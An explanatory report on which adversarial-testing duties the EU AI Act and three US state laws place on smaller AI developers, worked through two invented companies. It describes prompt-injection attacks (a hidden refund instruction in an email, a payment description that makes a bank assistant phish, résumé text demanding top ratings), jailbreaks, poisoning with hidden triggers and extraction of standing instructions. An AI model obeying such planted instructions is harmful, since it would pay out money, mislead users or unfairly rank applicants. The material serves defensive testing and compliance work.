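# Adversarial-testing duties of AI developers below the systemic-risk thresholds

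## What adversarial testing is, and where a duty to do it can come from

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking an AI model, or an application built on one, to find and fix the ways it fails. A tester may try to talk a chatbot into answering questions it should refuse, or hide a command in a document that an AI application will later read. Developers do this before release and again afterwards, because products change and attackers learn new methods.

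Laws expressly require only a few companies to do adversarial testing. The European Union's AI Act requires it of developers whose models exceed a systemic-risk threshold, which depends mainly on the computing power used in training. Most companies working with AI are far below that threshold. They train smaller models, adapt models that others have published, or rent access to a model and build a product on it. Whether they must also test their products this way is a harder question, because the rules that apply to them seldom mention adversarial testing.

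Two invented developers will serve as examples. The recruiter, a firm of 12 people, takes an open model, which anyone may download, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on the firm's own examples, to rank job applicants. The shop-assistant maker rents a model from another company and uses it to build an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds.

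### The model and the application around it

A model is a trained network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. On its own it cannot open an inbox or move money. The application around it, which the AI Act calls the AI system, supplies instructions, data, tools and an interface. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from two European standards bodies, makes the same distinction and treats the model as one component among several. The maker of the shop assistant rents the model and has added the standing instructions about when to refund, the link to the inbox and the tool that pays out.

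Suppose a customer emails a company to complain about a late parcel and adds a line, in white text on a white background, telling the company's AI assistant to issue a full refund. The application places the email after its maker's instructions and sends everything to the model as a single text. If the model treats the hidden line as an instruction, it outputs a request to the refund tool, and the application pays the refund. Nobody has broken into a server, and the model has done nothing its developer trained it to refuse, since paying refunds is the assistant's job.

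The model's developer can make this less likely by training the model to distrust instructions that appear in such places. But the developer cannot know that this application pays refunds, that any stranger can write to the inbox, or that the shop never refunds a parcel less than a week late. The application's maker knows those things, and only a test of the whole application covers them together.

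The same model can behave quite differently depending on how it is deployed. The AI developer Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 with a set of harmful requests in seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. In the consumer app, where Anthropic's own standing instructions come first, 99.53% were harmless. Failures fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 210 without any change to the model. A company that uses the model through the interface and writes no instructions of its own starts with the higher failure rate.

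Hidden instructions are harder to deal with than harmful requests because of how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares them with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by marking which part of a query is data, so that the database cannot execute it. This fix isn't available for a language model, which predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both its instructions and the email it is reading. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely. The post recommends limiting what the application can do, so that a model reading a stranger's email has only the powers one would give the stranger. That advice is hard to apply to the shop assistant, whose purpose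 is to read strangers' emails and pay them.

Real applications have the same weakness. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on the assistant in a bank's app. The attacker only had to send the target €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description field. When the target asked about recent transactions, the application fetched the description too, and the assistant delivered a phishing message inside the bank's own app. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the mechanism matches the refund case, and few people would have thought of a payment description as a way in.

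The success rate of such attacks varies widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in scenarios that included online shopping and email. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the assistant's reply to the user also gave no sign of it, so the user would probably have missed it. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper bound on attack success in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur in the world.

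Some newer models resist attacks much better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 5 in July, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of breaking that model within 15 attempts, against 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The news site The Decoder relays Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, with no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. But many of Anthropic's products add a filter that inspects what the agent reads, and some add a second that blocks dangerous actions. A company that builds its own application on a rented model might not get either.

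Low percentages can also mislead, because an attacker can try many times, for example by emailing a shop 200 times. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on, only 0.56% of the tries against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With the filter added, it broke 4.

### The main attacks

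*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can access. Some attackers can only type to the system, some can alter material it will read, and some can access the data or the model before release.

A user may attempt a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it is meant to make the application act against its intended use, as when a customer tells a support bot to ignore its instructions and grant a discount. One message can do both.

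In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the system reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a payment description. The refund case is an example, because the assistant works for the shop and receives the email as something to deal with. The recruiter should expect this kind of attack too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by the security company Barracuda. Its real-world examples include a résumé with hidden text telling a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10, and an invoice email with a hidden block that made the reader's AI assistant list a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign of this type but did not say how widespread it was.

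In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often only slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The input doesn't need to contain instructions. The textbook example is an image with faint noise added. At the recruiter, an applicant might reword a CV by trial and error until it ranks much higher.

Data poisoning happens earlier, in the model's training data. Someone who slipped examples into the recruiter's fine-tuning data could teach the model to favour a certain phrase. The open model might also have been tampered with before the recruiter obtained it, which is called model poisoning. The recruiter cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove the tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden triggers survived later fine-tuning.

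Extraction of confidential data covers attempts to make a system reveal personal details from its training data, another customer's messages, or the developer's standing instructions. An attacker can ask for the data directly or plant the request in content the system will read.

### Adversarial testing and its neighbours

Accuracy testing measures how well a system does on ordinary inputs. The recruiter might compare the model's rankings of many real CVs with those of experienced staff. It would learn how the model treats typical applicants, but almost nothing about how it treats one who is trying to cheat. The model could agree with the staff on every honest CV and still rank first any CV that contains a certain hidden sentence. If the test included no such CV, this flaw would not affect the accuracy score.

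Conventional penetration testing simulates attacks on servers, logins and program code. In the refund case all of those work as designed, so a penetration tester who looked only at them would pass the shop assistant. But a model that resists every hidden instruction is of little use if its database has no password. For this reason, CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional security outside the draft's scope while noting that conventional security requirements still apply.

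Software security methods also can't be applied to AI without changes. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European telecommunications standards body, gives several reasons. Testers often have no list of correct results to check against, so they may not be able to tell, for example, whether ranking an applicant fourth is wrong. Systems that keep learning can answer the same input differently later. And because data shapes the system's behaviour, the data needs testing as well as the program. The report's methods cover only the machine-learning component, but it adds that testing must also cover how the component fits into the rest of the system, which is where the shop assistant fails.

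Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs act as an attacker with a goal and no fixed script. A red team told to get an undeserved refund from the shop assistant will change its approach whenever one fails. The alternative, replaying a stored list of known attacks, is cheaper and easy to repeat after each update. But Anthropic warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

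The meaning of "red teaming" varies, so a customer who asks for it in a contract and a supplier who agrees may have different work in mind. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines it broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws, often but not always by adversarial methods. The CEN-CENELEC draft lists adversarial testing and red-team testing under separate headings, with further headings for poisoning and confidentiality.

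### Four sources of a duty to test

The clearest source of a duty is a statute that explicitly requires adversarial testing, because the developer can then argue about how much testing is enough but not about whether to test. The AI Act's rule for the largest models is an example, and the European Commission enforces it with fines. Neither the recruiter nor the shop-assistant maker seems likely to come under that rule.

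More often a statute demands a result, such as security, robustness or effective safeguards, and leaves the method open. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, those with certain sensitive uses such as hiring, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. A developer can hardly show that a model withstands such attempts unless someone has made them, so the CEN-CENELEC draft written to support the article includes a chapter on testing. The draft is still out for comment and is not binding. As it stands, it also lets a provider use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies them in its technical documentation. The Act itself is binding once its obligations apply, and national market surveillance authorities can investigate and issue fines.

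A duty to make a system secure does not always imply a duty to test it with attacks. If program code stops the shop assistant from paying more than €20 without a person's approval, an ordinary software test can establish that the limit holds, whatever the model does. David C recommends this sort of safeguard. The inference from one duty to the other is strongest where safety depends on the model's own behaviour, as it does for the recruiter, whose product is the model's judgment.

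Under liability for harm, no authority orders the developer to test beforehand, and a developer whose untested product hurts nobody pays nothing. But when someone has lost money or a job, a court may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, or whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and a missing test then becomes evidence. The injured person enforces this duty by suing, and its force depends on the size of the loss and on what can be proved. Public warnings make it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. The recruiter would struggle to argue this about hidden text in a CV, because the National Cyber Security Centre has used that attack as an example.

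The remaining source is agreement. A business customer can make adversarial testing a term of the contract, a company that rents out a model can require it in its terms of use, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover. Such a promise binds only those who made it, but it can be far more specific than a statute, down to the attacks to try and the date of the report. The other party enforces it by withholding payment, ending the contract, claiming damages or refusing an insurance claim. A customer's purchasing manager may well ask a firm of 12 people for test results long before any regulator does.

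Technical guidance does not create a duty by itself. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and, in its own words, "does not establish any legal standard". It can still matter legally through one of the other routes, when a contract incorporates it or when a court asks what a careful developer would have read.

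## Checking whether the duties for the largest models apply

A developer can usually do this check in an afternoon with three numbers: the model's parameter count, the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on, and the company's annual revenue. The two hypothetical developers in this report are far outside the duties for the largest models, both in the European Union and in the three American states with comparable laws. They should still do the check and keep a record of it, because a customer or an authority may ask, and because a small company can take on a large model's duties in at least one way without having trained anything.

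### Counting the computation

The laws measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that computers perform while training the model. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

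Suppose the recruiter's open model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training used 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. The recruiter then fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens, which adds 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^8), or 9.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, 1/75,000 of the compute the developer used. The shop-assistant maker does no training, so it adds zero FLOPs.

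| Model, modification or legal line | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| The recruiter's fine-tuning | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| EU: indicative line for a general-purpose model | 10^23 |
| EU: one third of the open model's compute | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| The open 8-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier model | 10^26 |

A developer that doesn't know how many tokens it used can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOPs. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

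The rules for counting training compute matter mainly to companies near the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. These companies must add up the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, including samples they later discarded. They can leave out evaluations and red teaming, so testing a model cannot push it over the threshold.

### The European line at 10^25

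The AI Act reserves its strictest model duties for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many applications. Under Article 51, such a model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still has that figure. The recruiter's open model was trained with about 7% of that compute.

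A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The period starts earlier if the provider already knows that the model will reach the threshold, which can be before training begins. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for example because benchmark results show that it is well behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, since it considers that the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

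The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, how autonomously the model can act, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, so a smaller but very popular model could qualify. The Commission must inform the provider of a designation, and the duties start from then.

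In April 2026, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* named no model designated as having systemic risk. This is weak evidence that there was none, since the page is not a register. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a company that rents a model should check its status there.

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models above the threshold to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale harms, for instance to public health or security, that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. A provider could meet this duty in full without testing whether the model can be tricked into refunding a parcel, so the maker of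 the shop assistant cannot rely on the provider's testing for its own product.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In his reading, the office expects every model provider to have checked the criteria already.

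### What smaller general-purpose models owe

Many models trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs still count as general-purpose, and their developers have lighter duties. The Act sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models, but under the indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The open model, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, meets both conditions.

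A model's parameter count alone doesn't show whether it meets the criterion. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, just short of the 10^23 threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The criterion also has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOPs, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

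The number does not seem to have changed since. In May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, describes 10^23 as the current criterion.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It does not require the provider to do adversarial testing or to report any as a separate item. Annex XI, which sets out what the technical documentation must contain, has one list for all providers and another for providers of models with systemic risk. The first list covers the model's design, training method, training data, compute and energy consumption. Adversarial testing appears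 only on the second list, with the qualifier "where applicable".

Smaller providers that have done adversarial testing should probably document it anyway. Under Article 53, the documentation includes the model's testing process and evaluation results, and Annex XI sets only the minimum content. A provider that red-teamed its model before release would struggle to argue that this was not part of the testing process. Providers must give the documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it.

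The developer of the recruiter's open model may be exempt from both kinds of documentation. The exemption covers providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk, as long as they do not charge for the model and they publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The recruiter may therefore never receive any account of whether anyone attacked the model or how it behaved under attack.

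### Companies that modify or rent a model

Fine-tuning can make a company the provider of the modified model, but only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning compute equal to one third of the original model's training compute, which is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs for the open model. The recruiter's fine-tuning takes 9.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, about 0.004% of the threshold. To reach it, the recruiter would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens instead of 200 million.

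Developers do not always publish enough to estimate the original model's compute. When they don't, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. The recruiter would then be at about 0.03% of the lower threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider. A company that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified model does too, and the company takes on the Article 55 duties, including adversarial testing.

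These are the Commission's interpretations, which guide its own enforcement, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule authoritatively on what the Act means. That uncertainty hardly matters for the recruiter, whose margin is wide, but it would matter more for a company whose fine-tuning used 25% of the original compute.

The shop-assistant maker has not modified the model, and the company it rents from is normally the model's provider. The exception arises when a developer offers a model only outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market. If a customer obtains such a model abroad, builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. With a model above 10^25, the shop-assistant maker would then owe the systemic-risk testing itself, which is far beyond what a small company could do. It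 should check the supplier's terms for such an exclusion before selling in the EU.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws cover developers of frontier models and place heavier obligations on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a small subsidiary of a very large group could be a large frontier developer.

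Skadden says New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. Davis Wright Tremaine doesn't mention this condition in its comparison, and New York has overhauled its act, so a developer near the threshold should check the amended text. The condition doesn't affect either of the invented companies. The open model used less than 1% of the compute of a frontier model.

The three laws do not expressly require adversarial testing, even of the developers they cover. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists their main duties as publishing a safety framework, issuing transparency reports, reporting critical safety incidents and registering with the state. A framework may well include adversarial tests, but the developer has some choice about that. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, and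 only for large frontier developers. In California and New York, the developer and the state check compliance.

All three laws also exclude many companies. A company with billions in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of them, though its model would be at five times the EU threshold. A start-up with a model above 10^26 operations but little revenue is exempt from the heaviest requirements, although in Illinois it still has some obligations as a frontier developer (Cooley, 2026). Companies that only rent a frontier model are also exempt, because the duties fall on whoever trains it.

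According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose frontier models are accessible to users in these states. Few developers are covered for now, because only a handful of models exceed 10^26. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

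### The argument about compute thresholds

The reasons for using compute are largely practical. A developer can calculate compute from numbers it already has, while there is no agreed test of a model's general capability. Companies also reserve their chips before a large training run, so they know the compute in advance and can notify the Commission before there is a model to benchmark.

A compute threshold also spares small firms, since a firm of 12 people would not cross it by accident. One of the Commission's examples assumes a chip that runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At this rate, 10^25 FLOPs would take 1,000 chips almost eight months. The recruiter's fine-tuning would take a single chip about five and a half hours.

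But the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and some very capable models fall below the threshold. The best-known case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on mathematics and coding benchmarks. According to DeepSeek's technical reports, the underlying model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's later training for reasoning added to this, but the total would have had to triple to reach 10^25.

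Distillation widens the gap because a small model trained on examples generated by a large one picks up some of the large one's ability. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total, only the compute used to generate the examples, and generating them takes little compute. If a model with 500 billion parameters generates a billion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 10^21 FLOPs, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

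DeepSeek showed how much this can achieve by fine-tuning several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models, which has 7 billion parameters and is slightly smaller than the recruiter's, solved 55.5% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Mathematics is a favourable case because developers can check the answers automatically and keep only the good examples. A small model may not catch up with a large one at some other tasks.

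Reasoning at run time causes a similar problem. The same trained model can be considerably more capable when it works through a problem at length than when it answers at once. The training that teaches a model to reason counts as training compute, but the extra computing the model does before answering does not.

The AI Act partly answers these objections. It presumes advanced capabilities above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute without presuming their absence below that threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the most advanced models would still have systemic-risk status under Article 51, and the Commission could also designate it. However, under the current guidelines only the compute figures trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to find out about such a model by other means.

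A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the 10^25 figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, but the figure had not changed by late November. If it stays the same while computing gets cheaper, mid-sized developers will start to cross it. A change in either direction is unlikely to affect the recruiter, because the open model would remain below the threshold even if the Commission cut it to 10^24.

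The objection that matters most to the two invented companies is that harm often depends on what an application does, which training compute doesn't measure. A hidden line in an email can cost the shop the same refund whether the model behind the assistant took 10^24 FLOPs to train or 10^26. A large model may be harder to fool, but none of those in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues was immune. This is a good reason not to treat a low compute figure as evidence of safety, but a weaker reason to abolish the thresholds, which exist to pick out the few developers who should be looking for systemic risks. The AI Act has separate rules for risky uses, and under those the order of the two companies may well be reversed, because the recruiter, with its five and a half hours of fine-tuning, ranks people for jobs, and hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

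## Classifying the application: when a use is high-risk

The European Union decides whether an AI application is high-risk by looking at what it is for. The test in Article 6 of the AI Act includes neither parameters nor training compute, so a company far below the thresholds for the largest models can still have substantial duties. The requirements for high-risk applications include robustness and cybersecurity. They apply from December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 to regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

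The same 8-billion-parameter model could run two tools that compare CVs with vacancies. An employment agency uses one to rank candidates for its caseworkers, and a jobseeker uses the other at home to find the vacancies that suit her best. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify the agency's tool as high-risk but not the jobseeker's, because she controls it and only she sees the results.

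These guidelines explain Article 6 with dozens of examples, but they are still a draft, published by the Commission on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation was extended to 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the latest developments without mentioning a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from them, so a company that classifies its product differently should keep a written explanation.

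### Regulated products

Article 6 applies only to AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A script that rejects every refund request above €20 just carries out a rule a person wrote, so it would normally fall outside the Act. Both invented products clearly qualify as AI systems because they are built on a language model.

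Article 6(1) covers products that have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. Annex I lists these laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment. AI in a toy therefore isn't high-risk merely because toys have a safety law. The same rule applies when the AI is supplied separately, as an update or a remote service.

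*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies the condition about third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards (official European technical standards) instead of using an outside assessor. The manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the old definition, a component qualified if it had a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the amendment's recitals, this definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that solely assist users, improve performance or automate a service do not have a safety function.

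The part of the definition about failure can matter just as much. In one example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. It has no safety function, but the Commission would still call it a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only adjusts heating times would not be one, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill. The draft guidelines quote the definition from before the amendment, so the Commission will have to revise this passage. Until then, a maker of gas appliances should work from the amended Article 3(14).

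Neither the recruiter nor the shop-assistant maker sells anything of this kind. The draft also excludes purely financial loss from endangerment, so a wrongly paid refund would not qualify.

### The list of sensitive uses

For most software companies the important provision is Article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Each area includes only certain uses, so a system used in one of them isn't automatically high-risk. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and point 5(b) covers assessing people's creditworthiness. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by formal amendment, but an authority cannot add one because it is worried about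 a particular product.

A use stays on the list even if a person remains in charge. The European Commission gives an example very close to the recruiter's product, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a ranking, such as a top five. The recruiters can overrule the ranking but rely mainly on it, and the Commission considers the tool high-risk. A tool need only appreciably influence the decision. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so a provider cannot use it to argue against that status.

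### How to read the intended purpose

Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Because the provider writes all of these, it has a lot of control over its own classification, though paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft guidelines limit this.

Suppose the shop-assistant maker advertised its product as an agent for every business decision. The advertisement neither mentions nor excludes hiring, and the rented model can rank CVs. The European Commission would treat hiring as part of the intended purpose. It takes this view of any system whose provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The maker would then be the provider of a high-risk system even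 if none of its customers used the product for hiring.

A disclaimer in the terms of service would not solve the problem. If the terms prohibit use in recruitment while a video on the home page shows the agent sorting job applications, the Commission goes by the overall presentation. Any limits on use have to be clear, specific and the same in every document. In a small company, whoever writes the website may therefore have to read the technical documentation.

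A provider is not responsible for every use of its product. The Act separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that the provider should still expect. If a provider consistently sells its product as a refund assistant and a shop uses it on job applications, the provider's product is still not high-risk. The distinction is less clear for a broadly marketed product, because the draft guidelines use foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes.

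### The exception for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files. It may improve work that a person has finished, for example by polishing the wording. It may look for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents. The European Commission reads all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The system must not materially influence the outcome.

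In hiring, a tool that schedules interviews is exempt. A tool that checks a lawyer's membership number against the official register is also exempt if it reports only whether the number is confirmed. A tool that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter has already specified the tasks and qualifications. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. A tool that scores documents, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", does more than a procedural task.

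None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, finances, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they will do a job is. The rule makes sense because the exception is meant for minor tasks that don't affect the substance of a decision, and evaluating the person contributes to that substance.

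The rule also covers cases that this reasoning doesn't explain. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern, which could meet the condition about past decisions. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, so it loses the exception even if it profiles no applicant. A similar system that checks anonymised data keeps the exception.

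The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. Before putting the product on the market, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where customers can look it up. The July amendment simplified the registration but kept both duties. An authority can ask for the documentation and, if it disagrees, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

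Developers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a product into small modules that each look exempt. The Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

### The two companies, with one fact changed

| Product | On the Annex III list? | Exception? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
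| The recruiter's tool ranks applicants | Yes, point 4(a) | No, because it profiles them | High-risk |
| The recruiter's tool only reformats CVs | Yes, point 4(a) | Yes | Not high-risk, but the recruiter must document and register it |
| The shop assistant issues refunds | No | Not needed | Not high-risk |
| The shop assistant assesses credit | Yes, point 5(b) | No, because it profiles customers | High-risk for most consumer credit |

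The recruiter's tool processes personal data to judge how suitable each applicant is, which is profiling, so no exception applies. The recruiter is the provider because it developed the system and offers it under its own name. The developer of the open model is not the provider of this system, even though it did almost all of the training.

Suppose the recruiter drops the ranking, and the tool only copies each CV into a standard template. The European Commission exempts a very similar tool, which organises CV information in a database that recruiters can search. In its draft, the Commission calls this work a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Elsewhere it accepts that both conditions can apply to procedural work done before an assessment starts, so the recruiter should record both grounds. The tool would lose the exception if it added a match score. It might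 also lose it if the templates fed directly into a ranking tool, because the Commission could then treat the two as one system.

Handling refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop-assistant maker needs no exception and has nothing to register. The maker could also let the assistant flag suspicious refund claims, since detecting fraud is different from assessing credit.

The result changes if the maker adds a feature that uses customers' income and payment history to decide who may pay in instalments. This is both a credit assessment and profiling. The feature would still be outside the high-risk class if it covered only non-essential credit, because the Commission limits point 5(b) to essential services. In its view, these include ordinary loans and credit but not travel loans or premium credit cards. A provider that relies on this limit must show the authority that its system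 is solely for non-essential services. The feature would also be outside the class if it scored only companies or only helped customers fill in a credit application.

Adding the credit feature would not subject the refunds to the high-risk requirements. According to the draft, the compliance assessment should cover only the high-risk purpose. That separation may be hard to maintain in a single agent, where a hidden instruction in an email about a refund could also affect a credit decision.

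### How a customer can become the provider

The provider has most of the duties for a high-risk system. Under Article 25(1), a company that developed nothing can become the provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A staffing agency that bought the recruiter's tool and sold it under its own brand would become the tool's provider, although the two companies can allocate the duties differently by contract.

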